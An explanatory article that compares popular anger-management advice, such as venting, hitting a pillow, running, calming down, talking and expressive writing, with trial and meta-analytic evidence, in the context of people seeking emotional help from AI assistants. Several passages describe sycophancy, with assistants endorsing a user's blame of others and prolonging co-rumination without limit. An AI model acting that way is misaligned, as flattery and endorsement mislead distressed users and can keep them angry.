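# AI assistants' self-help advice on anger and distress, compared with the clinical evidence

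## Emotion regulation, and how people ask AI assistants about it

Emotion regulation is anything a person does to change which emotions they have, how strong those emotions are or how they show them. Examples include taking a walk to calm down after an argument, holding back an angry reply, calling a friend to complain, and deciding that the driver who cut in was probably late for something important. Psychologists have studied these techniques for decades, and for anger they have run enough trials to compare some of them. Popular self-help advice is based partly on that research and partly on folk wisdom, most famously the idea that anger builds up in people who do not "let it out".

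Many people now ask AI assistants how to handle anger or distress. An AI assistant here means a general-purpose chatbot built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It differs from a purpose-built chatbot, which a company or research group designs to deliver one psychological intervention. An assistant will answer a question about anger at any hour, fluently and usually for free. Checking whether the answer agrees with the clinical trials requires a few terms from psychology and statistics.

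### Five points at which a person can change an emotion

The most useful classification of emotion regulation strategies comes from James Gross, a psychologist at Stanford University. Earlier researchers had asked people how they managed their moods and collected more than 200 strategies, a list too long to explain much. *The Emerging Field of Emotion Regulation* (Gross, 1998) sorts such strategies by when they act as an emotion develops. In Gross's account, a person meets a situation, attends to part of it and gives that part a meaning, which sets off tendencies to feel, act and react bodily. The person can intervene at five points in this process. One of his examples, loud music next door at three in the morning, can illustrate all five.

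1. Choosing the situation. Someone who knows that the neighbour has a party every Friday can sleep at a friend's flat.
2. Changing the situation. They can knock and ask the neighbour to turn the music down.
3. Directing attention. They can lie there planning a holiday, which is distraction. They can also go over the neighbour's past offences and how furious each one made them, which is rumination.
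4. Changing the interpretation. They can remember that the neighbour has just found work after a year without any. Psychologists call this reappraisal.
5. Changing the response. The anger has already arrived, and they can slow their breathing, or keep a polite face at the door.

Calming down belongs at the fifth point. It lowers arousal, meaning bodily activation such as a raised heart rate and tense muscles. Gross places relaxation, exercise and biofeedback at this point, along with alcohol and cigarettes. Suppression, or hiding the outward signs of a feeling, also acts at this point, but on the face and voice. The early experiments that Gross reviewed suggest that it is a poor substitute for calming down. People who held back their expressions reported less pride or amusement but no less disgust or sadness, and activity rose in their sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for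 effort.

Acceptance is harder to place. It means letting a feeling be there without fighting it or treating it as a failing. The neighbour and the music stay the same, but the person comes to see their own anger differently. Gross counts internal "situations" as well as external ones, and if one's own anger can be a situation, acceptance belongs with changing the interpretation. It could also belong to the fifth point, since it starts only once the feeling has arrived.

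Gross's scheme shows where a technique acts, but he says it does not settle which techniques work better. He also declines to call any of them good or bad in advance, because the same damping of emotion that steadies a surgeon can help a soldier to dehumanise an enemy. A technique that helps now can also do harm later, as when a shy person avoids parties, feels better that evening and grows lonelier over the years. Gross (2002) did argue, in *Emotion regulation*, that strategies acting early in an emotion should have different consequences from those acting late.

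*Emotion Regulation* (McRae and Gross, 2020), a later statement of the model, keeps the five families and places them in a sequence in which a person notices a need, selects a strategy and carries it out. Someone who types "how do I stop being so angry with my brother?" has already noticed the need and is asking the assistant to help select a strategy, which they will still have to carry out themselves.

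### Three things that "venting" covers

Venting means expressing anger or distress to get rid of it. The word covers at least three quite different activities. One is physical, such as hitting a pillow, smashing plates, or running hard until the anger is "out". Another is talking to someone. A third is writing, whether in a diary or in a letter that won't be sent.

All three start at the fifth point of Gross's model, when an emotion is already under way, but they affect it differently. Physical venting acts on the body's urge at full strength and raises arousal, at least while it lasts. Hitting a pillow therefore works against slow breathing, and a list of tips that offers both gives contradictory advice. The argument for hitting the pillow rests on the catharsis hypothesis, the claim that expressing anger discharges it. Gross's review gives an early reason to doubt this, since most of the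 studies he cites found that starting to express an emotion slightly strengthens the feeling.

Talking is less predictable because the other person responds. A friend may suggest a way to fix the problem, change the subject or offer a kinder interpretation of what happened. The two may also go over the same grievance repeatedly, which psychologists call co-rumination. Someone writing has no listener but has time to put events in order, and may reach a new interpretation or simply ruminate on paper.

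Messaging an assistant is partly like writing and partly like talking. The person types alone, as in a diary, but gets a reply within seconds that affects what they write next. Trials of diary writing and trials of conversations with friends therefore each apply only partly.

### How many people ask, and what they ask for

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 put the share of adults who use AI for emotional support or similar purposes at 10% to 35%, and much of the spread comes from the wording and the sample. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked the narrowest question. It surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) and found that 49% use chatbots at all and one in ten use them for emotional support or advice, rising to one in five among adults under 30. A 2026 poll by Elon University and The Washington Post, reported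 by Newsday, found 27%, but its category of personal, emotional or social queries also included entertainment and romantic chats.

The highest US figure comes from *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,805 adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025 and found that 35% used AI tools for mental health concerns at least one day in a typical week. This figure needs the most caution because the invitation announced a survey about seeking help for mental health, which may have drawn people with a personal interest. In the sample, 70% had seen a mental health professional at some time, and Ueda and colleagues say that the sample does not represent the country. Even in this sample, nearly 60% named family among the sources they usually turn to, and almost as many named friends.

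British figures look similar to the higher American ones. In a survey of 2,028 adults reported in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, according to GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support*. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found a figure of 31%, but only among people who use AI tools at least weekly, so the share of all adults is lower. In the same survey, 38% of respondents said they trust these tools at least somewhat on personal relationships.

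Two surveys by overlapping teams at RAND, a US research institute, asked young people nearly the same question about seeking help from AI, and both mentioned anger. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick et al., 2025) found that 13.1% of Americans aged 12 to 21 surveyed in February and March 2025 had sought advice or help from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor et al., 2026) reported a figure of 19.2% among 1,009 respondents by November 2025. The wording of the question had changed slightly, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

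Among users, the share who asked at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%. Multiplying these figures by the share of young people who were users in each survey gives about one young person in twelve asking at least monthly both times, so most of the growth seems to be in people who have tried it once or ask now and then.

In the November survey, 63.3% of the young users had told nobody. If an assistant gives them poor advice, a parent, friend or doctor is unlikely to hear of it and object.

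As for what people ask, the closest look comes from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, who questioned 270 people in 29 countries who regularly used ChatGPT for support. The data date from April 2024, so they describe older models, but the requests are probably much the same now. The researchers sorted them into seven purposes:

- reducing distress, including ways to calm down
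- handling relationships, from breakups to bullying
- learning about mental health conditions and services
- company, or somewhere to express feelings
- checking whether a reaction is normal
- improving well-being and self-understanding
- making a hard personal decision

A 21-year-old woman who was angry and upset wanted "a place to vent about it and feel somewhat validated without burdening someone". Another woman, aged 22, asked, "Was I overreacting with the whole situation?"

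Newer studies had similar findings. Users in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2026) talked most often about personal concerns, followed by social situations, and some described the chatbot as a sounding board for venting. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (2026), 100 people seeking psychotherapy at a German university clinic described their use in their own words. Sixteen wrote about using chatbots to analyse complicated situations, such as conflicts with other people, and 17 about using them to get through acute distress, in some cases suicidal thoughts.

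### Validation and endorsement

The two women in Luo's study wanted things that are easy to confuse. Validation means telling a person that their feeling is understandable, without judging whether their account of events is right. Endorsement means agreeing with their account of why something happened or who is to blame. If someone writes that their sister forgot their birthday because she has never cared about them, an assistant can validate their hurt without endorsing that explanation.

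Validation: "It makes sense that you feel hurt; most people would be if their sister forgot."

Endorsement: "You're right, she has never cared about you."

Both replies sound kind, but the first is about the user's feeling, which the user knows better than anyone, while the second is about the sister, whom the assistant knows only from one sentence by an angry user. The second reply also reinforces the interpretation that reappraisal would try to change, so a user who wanted to feel less angry may leave with a better reason to stay angry.

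### What different studies can show

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, so its advice about anger draws on trial reports, self-help books and forum posts alike. Developers then train it further on people's judgements of its replies, which favours answers people like, whether or not they are accurate.

Researchers have asked three separate questions about assistants. The first is whether an assistant knows the evidence, for instance when a tester asks it whether venting reduces anger. The second is whether its reply reflects that evidence when an upset person writes to it without asking for facts. The third is whether the person fares better for having used it. Good results on one question do not guarantee good results on the next. A model could answer questions about anger research correctly and still tell a furious user to punch a cushion,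 and a sound reply does not help a user who ignores it. *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures* (2026) is a study of the replies themselves, and it distinguishes validating an emotion, naming it, interpreting its context and inviting the person to reflect.

Users' own ratings are weak evidence of whether the advice helps. In the November 2025 survey by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of the young users called the advice at least somewhat helpful, but only 25% called it very helpful. The researchers warn that such ratings may partly reflect sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Luo and colleagues found that only one person in 270 rated ChatGPT as no help at all, but they had recruited only repeat users, and people who got nothing out of it had presumably stopped. The wider public is more skeptical.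 *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that, of 3,488 US adults asked about using chatbots for support with stress, 29% said they do more to hurt, 22% said they do more to help, and 31% were unsure. These answers are also opinions, and many came from people who had never used chatbots this way.

A deeper problem with ratings after the fact is that anger fades by itself. Suppose a man rates his anger at eight out of ten after a row, does a breathing exercise for 15 minutes and then rates it at four. He may credit the breathing, but his anger might have fallen just as far without it. To test this, researchers randomly assign people either to the technique or to a control group, which might sit quietly or wait for treatment, and measure both groups at the same times. Only the difference between the groups is evidence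 for the technique.

Researchers usually report that difference as an effect size, written d or g. They subtract one group's average from the other's and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If untreated people average 30 on an anger scale, treated people average 25 and the standard deviation is 10, then d is −0.5. The measure g is nearly the same number, corrected for small samples. In anger studies, a negative sign usually means less anger. With an effect size of 0.5 in the helpful direction, about 69% of treated people do better than the average untreated person, if scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

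A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes from many studies into one average, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies. The average depends on what the control groups did. If the control group was on a waiting list, an effect of −0.5 may include the benefits of a therapist's attention and of expecting to improve. The same effect is better evidence for the technique itself if the control group received a different treatment with equal attention.

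## Trials of letting anger out and of calming down

The catharsis hypothesis is named after *katharsis*, Greek for cleansing or purging. Its modern version goes back to the Viennese physicians Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud, who proposed in the 1890s that people with hysteria needed to discharge the emotion left behind by an old trauma. If the trauma was an insult or a threat, they thought, an act such as revenge could discharge it. Brad Bushman's *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002) describes the resulting idea as a hydraulic model, in which frustration produces anger that builds up like fluid in a closed system until the person either lets it out in small amounts or explodes.

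Researchers can test this by checking whether angry people who vent are less aggressive afterwards than angry people who do not. R. H. Hornberger ran one of the first experiments in 1959. An accomplice insulted the participants, half of them hammered nails for ten minutes, and then all of them had a chance to criticise the accomplice. Those who had hammered were more hostile than those who had not. By 1973 Albert Bandura, a leading researcher on aggression, was calling for a moratorium on catharsis theory and on venting in therapy. Four years later Russell Geen and Michael Quanty reviewed the experiments and concluded that venting does not reduce aggression and may increase it. They also found that expressing anger can lower arousal if a person directs it at whoever provoked them and does not expect retaliation. Hitting a substitute, such as a pillow, does not have that effect.

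Self-help authors kept recommending letting anger out. John Lee's *Facing the Fire* (1993) told readers who were angry at someone to "imagine his or her face on the pillow or punching bag" and hit it as hard as they could. Such advice can make people more eager to hit things. In a 1999 experiment by Bushman, Roy Baumeister and Angela Stack, described on the psychology blog You Are Not So Smart (2010), angry people were keenest to hit a punching bag if they had just read a fake newspaper article recommending it. Few people seem to want to do so without that kind of encouragement. When Bushman later angered 600 students and had them rate ten activities, only 6% of the men and 1% of the women put the punching bag first.

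### The punching-bag experiment

Those 600 students took part in Bushman's 2002 experiment, which tested Lee's advice almost literally. Each student wrote a paragraph on abortion, arguing for the side they supported, and believed that another student, who did not exist, would mark it. The essay came back with ratings near the bottom of the scale on every count and a handwritten comment, "This is one of the worst essays I have read!"

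Bushman then assigned the students at random to three groups, each with 100 men and 100 women.

- The rumination group put on boxing gloves and hit a 70-pound punching bag for as long and as hard as they liked, while thinking about the person who had marked the essay. A monitor showed them a photo of a student who was supposedly that person.
- The distraction group hit the same bag but thought about getting fit, and the monitor showed someone exercising.
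- The control group sat quietly for two minutes while the experimenter pretended to fix a computer.

To measure anger, Bushman had the students rate how well 15 adjectives, such as "angry" and "furious", described them at that moment. Each rating ran from 1 to 5, for a total between 15 and 75. To measure aggression, he had them play a reaction-time game against the supposed marker, in which the winner of each round could blast the loser with noise. The aggression score was based on how loud and how long a student made the blasts. Half the students played the game before rating their anger and half afterwards, and the order made no difference.

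The rumination group was the angriest, with an average score of 29.8, against 27.3 for the distraction group and 26.3 for the control group. Its differences from the other two groups were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce gaps that large, but they were small (d = 0.31 against the control group and 0.22 against the distraction group). The rumination group was also significantly more aggressive than the control group (d = 0.30). The distraction group was not significantly different from the control group in anger. Its aggression was between that of the other two groups and not significantly different from either.

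Catharsis theory predicts the reverse order, with the least anger in people who hit the bag while picturing the person who angered them. Extra exertion cannot explain the result, because the distraction group hit the bag more often (128 times on average, against 112) and was less angry. Bushman's explanation is that aggressive thoughts, feelings and impulses are linked in memory, so that activating one activates the others, as when someone in effect rehearses an attack by hitting a bag while picturing the offender.

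Summaries of the experiment tend to omit its limits. No group sat still and brooded, so Bushman could not separate the effect of hitting from the effect of thinking about the marker. His conclusion that people were better off doing nothing than venting is secure for those who thought about the marker, but much less so for those who thought about fitness. The anger was also mild. The control group averaged 26.3 over 15 adjectives, or about 1.75 each, which is between "very slightly or not at all" and "a little". How far the result applies to someone who has just found out about an affair is a matter of judgement.

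### The 2024 meta-analysis

More than twenty years later, Bushman returned to the question with Sophie Kjærvik. Kjærvik and Bushman (2024), in *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal*, pooled 154 research reports covering 10,189 people. They started from the two-factor theory of emotion, which Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer put forward in 1962. On this theory, an emotion needs bodily arousal, which determines its strength, and a mental label, which determines which emotion it is. People notice that their heart is pounding, look for a cause and name the feeling accordingly, such as fear after a near miss on the road or anger after an insult.

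If that is right, a person can reduce anger either by changing the label or by lowering the arousal. Reappraisal changes the label, and cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to do this in a structured course of practised skills. Other researchers had already pooled many trials of CBT, so Kjærvik and Bushman concentrated on arousal. They included studies that used an activity meant to raise or lower arousal, measured anger, hostility (lasting negative beliefs about other people) or aggression, and had either a control group or measurements before and after the activity.

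Activities that lower arousal, such as relaxation, meditation and slow yoga, had an average effect of g = −0.63. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, was −0.82 to −0.43. Activities that raise arousal, such as running, cycling and hitting things, had an average effect of −0.02 (−0.13 to 0.09). Both averages combine anger with hostility and aggression. For anger alone, they were −0.55 and −0.07.

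In PsyPost's *Effective anger reduction techniques revealed in comprehensive review of 154 studies*, the researchers said that activities that decrease arousal "are highly effective". In their paper, they add that the findings do not support venting or going for a run. A short tip based on these statements would be to calm down and not to vent or go for a run. The data support the three parts of that tip to quite different degrees.

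### Hitting things, and exercise in general

The average of −0.02 combines activities with very different results. Negative numbers in the table again mean improvement. The last column gives the number of separate results in each average, and one study could supply several.

| Activity | Effect size (g) | 95% confidence interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jogging | 0.71 | 0.07 to 1.42 | 17 |
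| Martial arts | −0.01 | −0.08 to 0.07 | 26 |
| Weight training | −0.04 | −0.16 to 0.08 | 15 |
| Walking | −0.07 | −0.45 to 0.30 | 10 |
| Punching or kicking an object | −0.13 | −0.30 to 0.03 | 7 |
| Aerobic exercise | −0.29 | −0.53 to −0.05 | 22 |
| Physical education classes | −0.30 | −0.49 to −0.12 | 13 |
| Ball sports | −0.36 | −0.67 to −0.05 | 7 |

Punching or kicking an object had a slightly favourable average effect, but it was not significant and came from only seven results. The broader group of aggressive activities, which includes rage rooms, paintball and screaming into a pillow, has 31 results, with an average of −0.03 and a narrow interval from −0.12 to 0.05. These activities are therefore unlikely to do much good or harm on average. These data don't show that hitting a pillow *will* make people angrier. The evidence for harm comes from experiments like Bushman's, in which people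 hit a bag while thinking about the person who had angered them, though most people may do the same when they hit a pillow.

Kjærvik and Bushman's breakdown by activity includes only physical activities. They also searched for studies of writing and journalling, but they give no figure for writing a diary or talking to a friend, so their results don't support a claim as broad as "venting doesn't work". There are separate studies of talking, with their own complications.

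Exercise as a whole appeared to help a little in the 54 results that compared the same people before and after (−0.18), but not in the 92 that compared exercisers with a separate control group (0.08). This is the pattern to expect if anger fades by itself and people attribute the change to exercise.

### One run, and several weeks of running

Jogging stands out in the table and is the basis for the advice against going for a run. Its interval ranges from almost no effect to a very large increase in anger. Kjærvik and Bushman speculate that jogging may be monotonous and frustrating, or that people on a treadmill may feel they lack control. In *Physical and Emotional Benefits of Different Exercise Environments Designed for Treadmill Running*, however, 30 people reported slightly less anger after running than before. They had very little anger before they ran, and the study had no comparison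 group that did not run.

*The efficacy of physical activity interventions in reducing antisocial behavior* (van der Sluys, Zijlmans and colleagues, 2022) seems to directly contradict the evidence that running is the worst thing an angry person can do. It pooled 20 controlled studies of exercise programmes lasting from two and a half weeks to more than a year. The programmes reduced anger and hostility by 0.42, and those based on walking, jogging or running had the largest effect, at −0.87.

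The −0.87 is less reliable than it looks. It rests on three studies, and the two that van der Sluys and colleagues list as purely walking or running programmes had 14 and 27 participants. One measured anger in men who did not otherwise exercise, and the other measured rule-breaking and aggressive behaviour in children with autism. The figure for anger and hostility comes from five studies, whose participants included prisoners and overweight schoolchildren. Only three of the 20 studies included adults, and van der Sluys and colleagues rated the general risk of bias as high. In the two studies that gave the control group equal attention without exercise, the exercisers did no better, so some of the benefit may come from an instructor's attention and other people's company.

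More recent work on young people found an effect in the same direction and has similar weaknesses. Zhang and Lee (2026), in *Effects of different types of physical exercise interventions on aggressive behavior*, pooled 12 studies of exercise programmes that measured anger in 1,709 children and adolescents, and found an effect of −0.64. Results varied widely between studies, and leaving out a single study made the average only borderline significant. Some of the programmes were yoga, which Kjærvik and Bushman count as a way of calming down.

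Van der Sluys and colleagues and Zhang and Lee all excluded single sessions of exercise, but someone who has just slammed down the phone is asking about a single session. The best explanation for the apparent contradiction is that a single session affects anger differently from repeated exercise. On the two-factor theory, a run would tend to keep someone angry, because their heart rate is high and the insult is recent enough for them to attribute the arousal to it. Bushman also describes a related effect, excitation transfer, in which arousal left over from exercise feeds into anger at a later provocation. This could happen to someone who runs round the block and goes straight back into the argument.

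Researchers studying an exercise programme usually measure anger after the arousal from the last session has worn off, so they detect slower changes, possibly in mood, self-control or social life. Kjærvik and Bushman's comparisons fit this account. Exercise reduced anger and aggression in everyday settings such as schools (−0.17), while the average effect in laboratories was an increase that fell just short of significance (0.26). Studies with more sessions found larger reductions. The studies also differ in other ways, so these comparisons support the explanation but don't prove it.

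Trials of one session after an upsetting event are scarce. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Acute exercise improves emotion regulation in college students following social stress*, put 72 students through a mock job interview and a mental arithmetic test. The students then spent 15 minutes on solo aerobics, aerobics in pairs, stretching or sitting still. Anger rose significantly in both aerobics groups and did not change significantly in the other two. However, the difference between the four groups was not significant, though with at most 18 people in each, the trial could have missed a real difference. The solo routine consisted largely of punches and kicks, so it was close to hitting the air. Stretching reduced depressed mood more than aerobics did.

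Still, people often feel better after exercise. Weinstein, van Aert and colleagues (2024), in *Affective responses to acute exercise*, pooled 103 studies of single sessions, comparing people before and after exercise. They found improvements in general mood (g = 0.34, where positive means better), anxiety (0.50) and depressive symptoms (0.41). They did not pool results for anger, and a run may improve someone's general mood without making them less angry.

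### How well calming down works

Calming down has much better support than hitting things. Anger fading by itself does not explain the effect of −0.63, since the benefit was at least as large in studies with a control group (−0.66) as in before-and-after studies (−0.58). The effect held up in randomized studies (−0.69) and was about the same in unpublished studies as in published ones. Relaxation (−0.45), mindfulness (−0.53) and yoga (−0.41) had moderate effects, and meditation had a very large one (−1.55).

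The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Single results ranged from a worsening, sometimes a large one, to an improvement of more than seven standard deviations, which is hard to believe of any psychological technique. The median, which such extremes hardly affect, was −0.51. Only seven of the 299 results on calming activities came from preregistered studies, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect data. This makes it harder to report only the flattering results. The average of those seven was large (−1.09), but the interval ran from −2.21 to just above zero, so they do not rule out that there is no effect.

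A more serious problem is that the effect depended on who did the rating. When participants rated themselves, calming activities had an effect of −0.68. When parents, teachers, partners or others rated them, the effect was −0.10 and not significant. Kjærvik and Bushman point out that people know their own feelings better than observers do, and that observers have biases too. That is reasonable, particularly for an emotion that people often hide, but participants also knew that they had taken a course meant to calm them, and may have rated themselves accordingly. The 23 results from observers are too few to exclude a moderate benefit (the interval runs from −0.44 to 0.24), but they still matter to someone who wants fewer shouting matches at home.

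The studies also provide little data on people who are angry at the time. Only 18 of the results came from experiments that provoked the participants. The average effect there was −0.22, on the edge of significance, compared with −0.68 in unprovoked participants. The −0.22 estimate is the relevant one for a user who types "I'm furious right now". Kjærvik and Bushman write in their discussion that calming worked "even when participants were provoked", which is more than their analysis supports.

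Most of the studies tested training programmes rather than single tips. The programmes averaged about 14 sessions of more than an hour and a half each, spread over eight weeks. Longer programmes did not do better, so shorter ones might also work, but this evidence does not extend to advice as brief as taking three deep breaths. Many programmes also taught people to think differently, through compassion exercises or elements of CBT. Those had an effect of −0.73, compared with −0.34 for activities that worked on the body alone. This fits the two-factor theory, in which arousal is only one of two components of an emotion, and it means that lowering arousal accounts for perhaps half of the reported effect.

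Digital programmes had an effect of −0.40, with an interval from −0.50 to −0.30. Therapist-led programmes had a larger effect, −0.61, though the differences between kinds of delivery were not significant. People can evidently learn to calm down without a therapist in the room. However, the digital programmes gave people guided practice, which an assistant does not do by listing "try deep breathing" among eight suggestions.

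A second team reached a similar estimate for mindfulness, the practice of paying attention to present experience without judging it. *The associations and effects of mindfulness on anger and aggression* (O'Dean, Summerell and colleagues, 2025) drew on 118 studies. In the experiments, mindfulness training reduced anger (d = −0.48) and aggression (d = −0.61). People who are more mindful by temperament also reported less anger, but the correlation was modest (r = −0.23), and that correlation alone could equally arise because calm people find it easier to be mindful.

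O'Dean and colleagues found larger effects when the control group did nothing than when it had an activity of its own, so the −0.48 probably overstates the effect of mindfulness itself. They call for more rigorous control groups. In *Feeling mad?*, an article for general readers, O'Dean, Summerell and Denson (2025) write that mindfulness "could help" with anger, which is a fairer description of this literature than "highly effective".

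### "Should I hit a pillow or go for a run?"

An accurate answer to that question, in one paragraph, would go roughly like this:

"Probably neither, if you want to be less angry in the next half hour. Hitting a pillow makes little difference on average, and you may well end up angrier if you picture the person you're angry with while you do it. A run is good for you and may lift your general mood, and people who exercise regularly for weeks might become less angry, though the studies behind that are weak. But a hard run straight after a row keeps your body worked up and might not help with the anger at all. You'd do better to calm your body by sitting somewhere quiet, breathing slowly and relaxing your muscles, and to think about something other than what they did. You can expect this to reduce the anger, but not to remove it. It works better if you practise it when you're calm, and better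 still if you also work on how you see the situation. If you really want to run, it would help to think about something else on the way and let your heart slow down before you pick the conversation up again."

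## Studies of talking and writing about distress

Typing a grievance to an AI assistant is much more like talking or writing about it than like hitting a punching bag, so studies of talking and writing are the fairer test of whether it helps. *Social Sharing of Emotion, Emotional Recovery, and Interpersonal Aspects* (Zech, Rimé and Nils, 2004) reports a survey in which 89% of 1,024 laypeople agreed that talking about an emotional experience brings relief, and almost none disagreed.

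Bernard Rimé, a psychologist at the University of Louvain in Belgium, calls talking to others about an emotional experience "the social sharing of emotion". His group has found that people tell somebody about at least 80% of their emotional experiences, usually on the same day and usually more than once. They mostly tell partners, relatives and close friends, and they talk about anger as readily as about joy.

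### Relief without faster recovery

Rimé's group measured recovery by asking people how strong an emotion had been at the time and how strong it was when they recalled the event later, then subtracting the second rating from the first. The studies generally found no link between how much people talked about an event and how much they recovered, although people who talked more should have recovered more if talking discharges emotion. When people looked back, events they had kept secret also upset them no more than events they had shared.

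These comparisons could hide a benefit, since people may talk most about whatever is hardest to get over. Zech and Rimé (2005) therefore ran two experiments, reported in *Is talking about an emotional experience helpful?* In one, participants talked for 20 minutes about the most upsetting event of their lives, focusing on either their feelings or the facts, while a control group talked about something trivial. In the other, 278 psychology students each interviewed two volunteers who had not got over a recent bad experience. Some volunteers talked about that experience for half an hour. Others talked about a different emotional event, about something trivial, or not at all.

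The emotional impact of the event fell over time in every group, and it fell no faster in people who had talked about their feelings, whether measured after three days, a week or two months. But they rated the session as more beneficial than the control groups did. In the second experiment they found it more relieving and comforting, and said it had helped them put their thoughts in order. Here too, the feeling fades by itself, and people may credit the talk for the change.

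Some results are more favourable, including one about anger. For *To share or not to share* (2014), researchers identified an episode of intense anger or sadness for each participant, then followed them for five days. Sharing anger had several benefits, some immediate and some delayed, whereas sharing sadness had only limited, delayed benefits. Participants chose whether to talk, so those whose anger was already easing may have been readier to do so. Still, the study is closer to everyday anger than most of the experiments are, and it is a good reason not to tell angry people that talking is useless.

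Closeness is a better-established benefit of talking about distress than relief is. Rauers and Riediger (2022), in *Ease of Mind or Ties That Bind?*, prompted 100 couples six times a day for 15 days to report any recent hassle, whether they had told their partner about it, and how they felt. Men felt better after telling their partner and women felt worse after listening, but by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. Both partners felt closer after one of them had shared a hassle, and sharing also predicted greater closeness two and a half years later. A user who confides in an assistant may feel relieved but won't become closer to their partner by doing so.

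### Co-rumination

Some kinds of talk seem to do harm. In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose described co-rumination between friends. According to *Problem Talk in Adolescence*, friends who co-ruminate talk about problems at length, go over the same ones again, speculate about them, encourage each other to continue and dwell on how bad they feel. Young people who do this tend to have closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. The closeness may be why they continue. Longitudinal studies cited in *The association of Big-Five personality with co-rumination and its trade-off effect* suggest that co-rumination and good friendships strengthen each other.

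The most recent of these studies, Lind and Gibb's *Co-Rumination with Peers Predicts Risk for Depression* (2026), followed 214 children, aged 8 to 14 at the start, and checked them for depression every six months for two years. About half had mothers with a history of major depression, and among those children co-rumination predicted a higher risk of becoming depressed.

Adults can get stuck in the same way. *Intrapersonal, interpersonal and social outcomes of the social sharing of emotion* (Rimé, Bouchat and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of women who had talked about a distressing experience. More than half were still talking about it three and six months later. The data fitted the idea that talking itself kept the experience alive better than the idea that the experience was unusually hard to get over. How much a woman talked at one point predicted how much she talked at the next,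 with a coefficient of 0.34 for the first three months and 0.61 for the next three. How far she had recovered predicted almost nothing about how much she talked later (−0.10 and 0.01).

None of this proves that co-rumination causes depression. Unhappy people have more problems to discuss, and most of the research is on adolescents. *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms* reports a protective effect in socially anxious children. How friends respond to a problem seems to matter more than how long they talk about it. Rimé and colleagues cite research in which co-rumination improved people's feelings less than distracting each other or solving the problem together did. Among girls, brooding together was associated with more depressive symptoms and reflecting together with fewer.

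Co-rumination with a friend is limited partly because the friend eventually gets bored, changes the subject or goes home. An assistant removes that limit because it can go over the same grievance for as long as the user likes.

### Expressive writing

Writing in private has no listener to prolong the discussion, or to offer another view. The American psychologist James Pennebaker developed the standard procedure, now called expressive writing, in the 1980s. It usually goes like this:

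1. The person sits alone and picks a stressful or traumatic event from their past.
2. They write about it for 15 to 30 minutes, letting go and exploring their deepest thoughts and feelings.
3. They do the same on several consecutive days.
4. Nobody comments on what they have written.
5. A control group writes about trivial topics on the same schedule, and the researchers compare the two groups over the following weeks or months.

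In the first experiment, from 1986, 46 students wrote for 15 minutes on each of four days. *Research on Expressive Writing in Psychology* lists the topics assigned to the four groups as something trivial, the feelings about a trauma, the facts of it, or both feelings and facts. The students who wrote about both made fewer visits to the health centre over the next six months. The result is interesting, but it comes from about a dozen students per group and concerns health centre visits, not anger. Zech and colleagues point out that the design does not test whether the memory becomes less upsetting. Writing in solitude might, for example, make people want company, and the company might do them good.

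Later studies have had inconsistent results. According to *Effectiveness of online expressive writing in reducing psychological distress*, the largest meta-analysis found a significant benefit for depression, anxiety and distress, while several others found little or no benefit for mental health. Lee, Kim and Lim (2023), in *Do expressive writing interventions have positive effects on Koreans?*, also note that results differ widely between studies.

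The newest review, *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals* from 2026, covers only health workers. Depressive and post-traumatic symptoms improved most consistently, and anxiety responded less. In one of the studies it reviewed, the average depression score fell from 3.93 to 3.03, an effect of 0.29, while anxiety went from 7.39 to 7.32. Those are changes over time, so they may include recovery that would have happened without any writing.

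*Chasing elusive expressive writing effects* (Rude, Lantrip and colleagues, 2023) examined why the benefit of expressive writing is so hard to reproduce. Writers did better when the instructions encouraged them to accept their emotions, and when they engaged with the task. A suggestion to "write it all down" usually includes neither that instruction nor repeated sessions. It is still reasonable advice because it is free, but the benefit is likely to be small.

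Chatting to an assistant departs further from Pennebaker's procedure, because the assistant replies to every message. Rimé and colleagues cite studies in which people who wrote privately used a much higher proportion of emotion words than people who talked. The talkers focused on reporting facts and convincing the listener. Someone typing to an assistant could express emotions or focus on facts and persuasion, but a person trying to prove that their brother is in the wrong is not doing what Pennebaker's students did.

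### Debriefing after trauma

Psychological debriefing, common in the 1980s and 1990s, aimed to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma* describes the usual format as a single session, for a group or one person, within hours or days of a traumatic event. The session covered common reactions to trauma, let people share their experiences and have them validated, and prepared them for what might come. In the group version, participants described what had happened, what they had thought and what the worst part had been.

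*Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress* summarises two reviews that together covered 13 trials, and neither found that a single debriefing session after trauma prevented PTSD. Of the 11 trials in the 2003 review, six found no difference and two found that people who had the session did worse. Harm was more likely to appear in the trials with the longest follow-up. One review was of moderate quality and the other of low quality, but later work supports their main finding. *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, a 2023 meta-analysis of debriefing after trauma at work, found a significant benefit in four controlled studies and significant harm in one, with no consistent benefit overall. Most treatment guidelines now advise against offering debriefing routinely.

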